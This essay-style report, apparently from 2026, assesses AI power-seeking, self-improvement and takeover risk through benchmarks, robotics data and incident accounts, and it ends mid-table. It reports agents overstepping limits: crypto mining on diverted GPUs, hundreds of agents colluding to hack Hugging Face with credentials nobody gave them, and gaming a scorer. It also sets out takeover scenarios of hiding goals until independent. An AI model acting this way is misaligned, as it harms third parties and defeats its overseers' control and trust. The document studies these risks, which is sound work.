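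*SysAdmin* (2026), from Propensity Labs, tests the theory more directly. It makes leading models administrators of a realistic Linux system and looks for five behaviours: acquiring resources, preserving themselves, increasing their autonomy, modifying their environment and concealing what they do. The estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent, depending on the model. When the experimenters explicitly told models to seek power, the test detected it every time, so the low rates are probably not due to the test missing such behaviour. Gaming the task's specification and resisting changes to goals were more pronounced.

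The experimenters corrected these rates using human-labelled cases, which is important when the behaviour is rare. If an automatic judge wrongly flags 5 percent of runs that contain no power-seeking, a model that never seeks power will appear to do so in 5 percent of runs.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests agents at a computer terminal with little prompting toward misbehaviour, and varies whether anyone is monitoring, how useful the forbidden step would be, and whether the honest route to finishing the task is blocked. Blocking the honest route is especially informative because an agent that misbehaves only then is probably taking a shortcut.

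The benchmark uses 168 runs per model, which is enough to find common behaviour but not rare behaviour. A behaviour that appeared in none of the 168 runs could still have a true rate of nearly 2 percent, or about 200 agents at a company running 10,000.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is an agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by its developers, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations to earn digital money. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The developers' logs showed that the agent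 had started the steps that led to the violations.

The developers concluded that the agent had diverted graphics processors from its own training to mining cryptocurrency. In one case it also opened a channel through which an outsider could have reached the system. Axios covered the incident for a wider audience in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The agent crossed the boundary its developers had set, but they do not report that it copied itself or ran anywhere else.

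Of all the incidents, this one looks most like a textbook instrumental goal. Money is useful for almost anything, and nobody had asked the agent to mine. The tasks did not require mining either, so it is unlikely to have been a shortcut. The developers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning, but they do not report the number of episodes, the agent's reasoning, where the proceeds went, or any attempt to spend them. Mining software is common on the internet, and an agent trying out commands might reproduce it with no plan for the money.

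### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The July incident is much better documented. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, to test models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

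The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared company system. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained deep access to its servers, using credentials and outside computing resources that nobody had given them. OpenAI did not know at the time what its agents were doing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

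Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the attack as a theft of benchmark solutions. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer reached the wrong way. They recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but more than 90 percent of those active on the message board at the height of the attack took part.

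The best evidence that this was a shortcut comes from one of the leading agents, which hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to its own test targets and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. By then the group had access to private databases at a major AI company. An agent with a lasting desire for resources would presumably have valued that access whether or not it helped with the test.

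Other behaviour is hard to explain by self-preservation, or by each agent wanting only its own passing score. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, and some crashed or ended their own runs, to gain information for the others. Many of the volunteers, though, had little left to lose. Wijk and colleagues noticed a general inclination to help "peers", and an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had practised collaborating in training. Over four days, the agents together also accumulated more tools, credentials and access than any of them could have gathered alone.

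No one knows what the agents would have done with that stock after fooling the scorer. Most of the agents on the board stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them. The investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

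### Other incidents in real use

Other agents had gone beyond their instructions before the July agents did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its bounds and used some deception. METR took 18 of the cases from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, which mostly describe what it believes was real use. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs. METR depends largely on what companies notice and choose to publish, so it can't rule out much worse cases.

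METR's *Progress Report* (2026), published before the July attack, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish them or appear to finish them. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. It judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not to hide a large one from an active investigation.

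### Models that suspect a test

A low rate of misbehaviour in an experiment is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside it. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it otherwise would. Realistic settings such as those in *SysAdmin* and *Instrumental Choices* should make a test harder to recognise, but a capable model may still notice that the setting is artificial.

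If models behave better when they suspect a test, a low measured rate of misbehaviour could be badly misleading. A model that suspected a test in 90 percent of scenarios, and behaved perfectly in all of those, could have an overall misbehaviour rate of 3 percent while misbehaving in 30 percent of the scenarios where it suspected nothing. This is an invented worst case, since a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it is being tested, or may behave the same way regardless.

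Knowing about a test doesn't always make a model behave better, either. The agents in July knew that something would score them, and much of the damage came from their efforts to fool the scorer. A model might behave honestly when it thinks a test measures honesty, but cheat when it thinks the test measures skill. Records of ordinary use partly avoid this problem, but they include only behaviour that someone noticed.

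### How to tell the explanations apart

The classic example of the difficulty, described on OpenAI's alignment blog, is an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Moving the coin shows whether an agent is seeking the coin or just running right, and similar changes to test environments could help researchers study resource-seeking.

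| Change to the experiment | Lasting desire for resources | Shortcut on a task | Imitation of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the task solvable by honest means | Still takes resources | Mostly stops | Little change |
| Leave extra access open after the task ends | Keeps it and adds to it | Ignores it | Depends on the pattern it is copying |
| Make the resources useless for the task | Still takes them | Stops | Little change |
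| Reword the story but keep the same payoffs | Little change | Little change | Large change |

These are expectations, and real agents may be mixtures. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes some that would fit more than one column. An AI might want a high reward on its present task, which would make it a cheat, or it might want people to keep deploying it, whatever its reward. The second kind would behave well on most tests because good behaviour gets a model deployed. But it would also care about what happens after any single task ends.

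Reasoning logs also help, if they accurately reflect the agent's reasoning. The July logs are the main reason to think the agents' goals involved the scorer, and comparable logs from ROME might show whether money served any goal it had. Imitation wouldn't be reassuring in itself, since an agent that imitates theft still steals. But it would make prolonged resource accumulation less likely, because the agent would have no goal of its own to sustain the effort.

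The balance among the three could change with training. *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed*, a LessWrong post, argues that today's models are still largely simulators of text, and that reinforcement learning on long tasks will turn them into systems that choose actions for their consequences. Collecting money and computers early may be the best way to complete a year-long task, and the training would reward that.

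An agent engaged in open-ended accumulation would gather resources, use them to gather more, and continue after its task no longer needed them. The runaway numbers in *BioBlue* were entries in a text game, and they lowered the model's score. *SysAdmin* measures how often agents seek power, but not whether they would ever stop. A direct test would be to give an agent some spare money, leave it running for several weeks after it finished its task, and record how much it owned at the end of each week.

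## How far AI can speed up its own improvement

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were good at breaking into computers. An agent with the same skills and a lasting goal of acquiring resources might steal a lot of money and computing time, but those skills would not let it run a steel industry. The runaway argument depends on AI becoming much more capable, which people usually expect because AI can help improve AI.

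*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) traces the idea of self-improving AI to the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work would also design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

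### Returns to research

When AI is used to improve AI, progress keeps accelerating only if the AI gets better at research faster than the research problems get harder. The problems get harder because easy discoveries tend to come first.

Software quality is said to double whenever a new method achieves the same ability with half the computation. The returns parameter r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the research done so far.

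Doubling quality once more means multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. Now suppose that AI supplies all the effort, using a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good then does research twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling compared with the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

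If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows but never stops. The table uses an illustrative four months for the first doubling.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 6,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 18 years |
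| 1 | 1 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years 1 month |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 10 months |

For any r above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is about three years when r is 1.2. No real system can do that, so some limit must slow the growth before then.

Davidson and colleagues use Davidson and Houlden's (2025) estimate that r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Across that range, the same thousandfold improvement could take anywhere from ten months to six thousand years. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI run from 0.8 to 3.5, depending on the area of AI. Davidson and colleagues think there is about a 50 percent chance that software progress will accelerate by itself once AI does all the research. The evidence comes from research done by people, and r could fall as fewer improvements remain to be found.

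The formula holds the number of chips fixed, but companies keep buying more, so a value below 1 would still allow a burst of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the total intellectual work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. This makes little difference while AI does a small share of research, but once its share rivals the human share, total research effort would start growing at roughly the AI rate.

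### Software, chips and chip factories

Better software is only one way to improve AI. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, and give very rough figures for each.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | about a trillionfold |
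| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, and building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

They expect the loops to start in this order and then run together. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology combined, and about 90 percent for all three. These odds leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow the process.

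The slowest loop is the most likely to have r above 1. Robots that can build robots give twice the output for twice the input, so even a small improvement in their design would be enough. The historical record is also promising for chip technology, where each doubling of hardware research has produced about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. Thinking alone, without laboratories, would achieve less.

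The estimate of how much software could improve is the least certain figure in the table. It assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations to train, while a person's learning takes about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would therefore give a 100,000-fold gain, and Davidson and colleagues guess that a further ten-millionfold gain might be possible.

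The delays make the most sudden scenarios unlikely, including Bostrom's scenario in which AI leaps past human level within days. Each round of improvement that requires training a new model takes months, at least until training gets faster. Companies can improve a finished model more quickly, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools.

Only chip production needs large physical growth. The software loop could run in existing data centres, so AI might become much better at engineering before any new mines opened. A company could then start the physical expansion with far more engineering skill than it has now.

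### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

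The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index combines hundreds of tests into one score by placing models and tests on a common scale of ability and difficulty, so models don't all have to take the same tests. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the second slope by the first. METR got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

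METR guessed that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help competitors, so the public has to take much of this on trust.

The finding surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also points out that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

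Anthropic was more cautious in its public account. In August it wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

A doubling in the speed of research is compatible with any value of r, because a single large addition of machine labour would speed up research even if each later doubling took longer. Better evidence that r is above 1 would be research that kept accelerating without a matching increase in chips or staff.

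### What Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. No category of work was fully autonomous, but Claude at least collaborated in more than 90 percent of the work. Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records and sorted into categories. Claude studied how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

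The 26 percent figure has an obvious weakness, which is that a model rated the work of its own family. It also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining work could raise that considerably.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from these figures that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Half a year of data is weak support for this projection. The remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

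### Google's different answer

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

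These statements can be compatible. If each advance takes more work than the last, a lab needs more and more help just to maintain its pace, so AI could contribute a great deal without progress visibly speeding up. Kavukcuoglu also spoke several weeks after the report, and the gains he described may have been more recent.

Google and Anthropic may be progressing at different rates, but their measurements would be hard to compare even so, because Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal tests and has few tests in common with the public index. Adding other developers lowers METR's estimate, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) considers other explanations for a steeper trend, including a company catching up with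 its rivals and a single unusually large training run, neither of which would recur indefinitely.

### Computing power and slow experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million brilliant AI researchers sharing one small data centre would spend most of their time waiting. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which

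software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here labour includes both people and AI, and research compute is the computing power available for experiments. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress only 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and research compute makes it four times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reason to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80 percent to less than half.

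The same model raises the threshold for a software explosion if r measures the return to labour and compute together. With compute fixed, doubling AI labour raises the research rate by a factor of only 2^0.55, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 is for intellectual effort alone, so its threshold is still 1.

Bottlenecks among human tasks have a similar effect. Thomas Kwa, giving his own view rather than METR's, considered researchers who spend half their time coding and whose code output rises eightfold. If code and other work can partly substitute for each other, the researchers' productivity might rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If every result needs a fixed amount of other work that nobody can speed up, productivity could at most double.

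Those who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Small test runs can settle some questions without a three-month training run. These replies are reasonable, but some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, so someone eventually has to run the large experiment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which leaves open what happens after several years of acceleration.

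### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score the result. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability, apparently beginning with the reasoning models of 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's estimate has the same limitation because it covers well-specified tasks.

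An automated lab could get around part of this by trying many directions and keeping whatever raises a score. That would help most where the score measures ability well, but scores are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Enough skill to run industry

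The third premise is usually about AI that far exceeds human ability, but the industrial steps of the argument could work with less capable AI. They require AI that can design a pump, work out why a furnace keeps failing and make next year's robots cheaper than this year's. People already do all of this, so large numbers of AI systems that did it equally well at low cost might be enough.

Diminishing returns are a weaker objection to the runaway argument than to an unlimited intelligence explosion. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, AI software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, with later growth coming from better chips and more factories. They count a thousandfold gain as one jump the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If such a jump produced AI that was competent at industrial engineering, the physical expansion could begin even though software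 progress had slowed.

Success at AI research doesn't guarantee skill in other fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where reasoning or simulation is enough, and slower progress where experiments are expensive or take a long time. Many industrial problems require such experiments. For example, an AI metallurgist would still have to wait months to learn whether a new alloy cracks under load.

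Far greater intelligence would matter more if people tried to stop the expansion. An AI with ordinary engineering skill could run factories with their owners' consent, but taking them from unwilling owners would be much harder.

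## How software could come to control physical production

Every AI system now running depends on people who mine, build, make repairs and keep the power on. If they all stopped work, power stations would shut down and the AI systems would stop soon after. A misaligned system acting to keep itself running would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive, at least until machines could do those jobs.

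### What self-sufficiency would require

In a January 2026 blog post, Ajeya Cotra described a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI. A population of AI systems reaches it if the systems would keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every person died. She counts the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry as part of the population.

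Much of the work would be maintenance. To keep running, the system would have to repair its power lines, cooling equipment and buildings, and eventually replace them. To grow, it would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Over longer periods it would need substitutes for materials that ran short, and protection from its own pollution and from geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids.

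The milestone depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might know how to run a power station with robots, but if people were still running the stations when they died, the grid could fail before the AI had built enough robots to replace them. Cotra doubts that people would take long to install what AI could run. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations within a couple of years of AI being able to do the work.

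Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debated that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about self-driving cars. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

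An AI would need to be self-sufficient to survive after killing everyone, but it might be able to take control before then. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical jobs. A shortage of robots is therefore much better protection against extinction than against loss of control.

### The jobs that people still do

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but neither bases this on a count. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain, recording which steps people do and which steps machines do, and to update the map as the number of people involved falls.

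That map would be hard to draw because the industries that serve AI also depend on the rest of the economy. A chip factory needs pure chemicals, the chemical plant needs pumps, and the pumps need bearings and seals. A system trying only to survive could manage with far fewer chips than the world makes now, but it would still have to make as many kinds of things. A chip-etching machine has the same number of different parts whether it etches a thousand chips or a billion. Stockpiles and simpler, older chips would help, so the smallest workable industry might be much smaller than today's, but nobody knows how much smaller.

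Many of the jobs Lee considers hard to automate are scattered and awkward, such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect cables. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. A machine that does 99 percent of a job still needs a person nearby for the rest.

Chip factories have a different problem, because much of the knowledge needed to run them is in the heads of their staff. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her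 first reply seems stronger. Adapting a chip factory can take many months, so an AI learning by trial and error could wait a long time for each result.

The robots themselves also need repair. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on its battery and breaks after a few days. Six years ago he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company he visited has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profits are part of the reason.

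According to IMD, a business school, the Japanese company FANUC has run a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001 in which robots assemble other robots without lights, heating or human supervision. But assembly is a late step in production, and the factory still needs metal, electronics and electricity from outside. A single robot probably won't be able to copy itself, and Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect self-replication to come from a whole set of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

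### Robots in late 2026

Humanoid robots get most of the attention because they could use tools and buildings designed for people. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted just over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports Counterpoint's third-quarter figure of more than 16,000, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000.

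Other counts differ widely. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 humanoid robots shipped from China in the first half of the year, or 97 percent of the world total. The body did not disclose its method. American makers are far behind, with Figure AI and Tesla each shipping a few hundred at most in 2025, according to figures in Fortune.

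Few of these machines do industrial work. Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and another 19 percent to service jobs such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. DIGITIMES reports that third-quarter growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public places. Counterpoint Research's earlier *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 percent of installations in 2027. That would require their share to quadruple in a year.

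The price of a humanoid robot depends on what it is for. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. Humanoids for factories currently cost much more. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for about 820 million yuan, or roughly 760,000 yuan (more than $100,000) per robot, including the services sold with it.

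Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. This assumes the robot is as fast as the worker and needs no supervision or repairs. A $110,000 robot that worked half the time at half the speed would take about twenty months. That could still be a good investment, but only if the robot lasted that long.

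UBTECH's robots have carried, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. Counterpoint reports that another company, AGIBOT, has deployed groups of robots on lines making consumer electronics and car components. The machines do best at repetitive handling of solid objects and have more trouble with soft materials. According to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), two pieces of fabric are difficult to separate because they slip if the robot grips too lightly and distort if it grips too hard. Industry executives quoted in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) say the machines also struggle with tasks that need intuition or depart from a programmed routine. People are still faster, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

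Most of this evidence comes from trials and demonstrations, so it is hard to say how reliable the robots are. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, and that outsiders have no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try.

People disagree about whether the main obstacle is the robots' bodies or their control software. Cotra thinks it is probably the software. Binder agrees, pointing out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s and that amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks. Lee puts more weight on touch, durability and the cost of repairs.

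If Cotra and Binder are right, a software update could make existing robots far more useful, but there would still be very few of them. Counterpoint projects shipments of just over 50,000 for 2026, about three times the previous year's total. If shipments kept tripling each year, they would reach 10 million a year in under five years. If they doubled each year, it would take nearly eight.

### Handing over production because it pays

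An AI could direct physical production long before there were enough robots to do the work, because directing human workers needs only better software. In the first stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe, people do the manual labour under AI direction. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI advises each of them in real time, reorganizes whole factories, and coordinates large projects.

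They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, with workers becoming about twice as productive, better-run firms contributing a factor of three, and a shift of office workers into manual jobs contributing another factor of two. They call the work a rough research note. The estimate is probably too high for the short run. The factors may overlap, since the best firms do well partly because they hire the best workers. Ten times the output would also take far more ore, electricity and machinery, which good instructions alone can't supply.

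Robots would then gradually take over work wherever they were cheaper. No one would have to decide to put AI in charge of industry. A company would decide that its AI scheduled repairs better than its managers did, and later that it needed fewer managers. The owners would keep their legal rights, but fewer and fewer people would know enough to run the plant without the AI or to judge its decisions.

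This route assumes that AI becomes a cheap and competent manager, and that workers accept its orders. It doesn't assume that the AI has bad goals, or any goals of its own. Lee expects that an AI could run a whole society by managing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, but hopes that people would not put up with it. Delivery drivers already take instructions from an app, so many people would probably accept an AI manager if the pay were good.

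Some jobs would be hard to automate, but they might do little to slow growth. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. Those jobs matter much more for control, because if the remaining task is essential, the people who do it can still stop production, however large the industry has become.

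### Keeping up with rivals

Owners may have to automate even if they would rather not. Binder concludes that "someone would say yes" to the robots. He argues that if one American state regulated them out of use, the factories would move to another state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base, and with it more weapons. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology.

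Software could come to control physical production without any machine rebelling. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage. An authoritarian country could build factories faster than its rivals even if one of them built the most capable AI. They also discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined.

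The argument assumes that industrial capacity turns into power quickly enough to frighten rivals, and that rivals can't make a deal they trust. The second assumption is weaker for factories than for software, since a new steelworks is much easier to observe than a training run. Binder's claim that somebody would always say yes also depends on their being able to get the equipment. Nearly all humanoid robots now come from China, and Cotra describes the Taiwanese company TSMC as the bottleneck for making AI chips. While supply remains this concentrated, a few governments could deny a small country the machines it needs to start. That would become harder as more countries learned to make them.

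### Deception or force

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the best-known recent story of a hostile takeover in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes it. An AI called Sable gets around its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and improves itself into a superintelligence. It then invents microscopic factories that copy themselves and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

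This story depends heavily on the microscopic factories, which let Sable skip the slow process of building and repairing millions of robots. Kraus accepts that a superintelligence might greatly speed up science, but doubts that inventing such factories would be easy, especially for a system only moderately beyond human ability. Cotra thinks it is hard to show that a route through radically new technology is very unlikely. Lee disagrees, and expects discoveries of that kind to take longer.

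Kraus also objects that the people in the story are implausibly passive. Sable's developers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Tighter security at AI companies and laboratories would block several of the steps. Events since he wrote support both sides. Outside evaluators do test leading models, but OpenAI did not notice at the time that hundreds of its agents were attacking another company.

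An AI takeover might not need new technology. An essay on the blog Cold Takes argues that AI systems with only human-level ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, by coming to rival civilization in population and resources. It compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who can act only through the internet. The AI systems would need help from people on Earth. Cotra notes that in the scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned system gets its infrastructure by secretly manipulating or coercing people.

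This route assumes the most about AI. The system must have a lasting goal that conflicts with human interests, hide that goal, and beat opponents that may include other AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AIs might instead cooperate with one another and leave people out. The July agents' willingness to help their peers is some evidence for this, although they were working on the same test and had practised collaborating.

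A misaligned system would have less to do if people, driven by profit and rivalry, had already built the factories. It could wait while people installed the robots, connected them to its software and came to rely on them. It would need deception or force only at the end.

### Withholding power, parts and labour

While AI depends on people, they can stop it by cutting off its electricity, which works within minutes once any backup supply runs out. They can also refuse to supply chips or spare parts, which takes longer, or stop working.

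Building an independent industry in secret would also be very difficult, because mines, power stations and chip factories are large, take years to build and need deliveries from many suppliers. Software is much easier to hide, yet METR doubted that agents could conceal a large rogue deployment from an active investigation.

Visible construction is a safeguard only if it alarms people, and a solar farm that a company orders on its AI's recommendation looks like any other. The size of the construction is therefore a good reason to doubt that a rogue system could build an economy in secret, but it offers little protection if the owners want the economy built.

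A misaligned system could also cooperate until it no longer needed people. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of what a system would do once it was independent, since a trustworthy system and one waiting for its chance would have behaved the same way. Keeping this up would be difficult, because every copy would have to conceal the same intention for years, and Kraus suggests that cheap AI monitors could continuously read a system's memories and messages for signs of a plan. The July agents did not wait in this way. If misaligned systems keep making conspicuous mistakes while they still depend on people, there will be time to respond.

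The owners may not want to respond. Switching off a system that runs half a country's industry would cost them a fortune and give an advantage to any rival that kept its own system running. Ordinary citizens might have less influence by then, since a strike has no force if nobody needs the strikers' work. Binder points out that governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation could make every state like one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its population.

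### When switching off stops being practical

A simple model shows how long people would have to hold out if they withdrew their labour and parts but the machines still had power. Let L be the average lifetime of a robot in years, and let R be the number of replacements that an average robot makes in its lifetime without human help. If R is above 1, the robot population grows without people. If R is below 1, it shrinks, and the time it takes to halve is

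0.69 × L ÷ (1 − R)

| Replacements per robot (R) | Robots last 1 year | Robots last 3 years | Robots last 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
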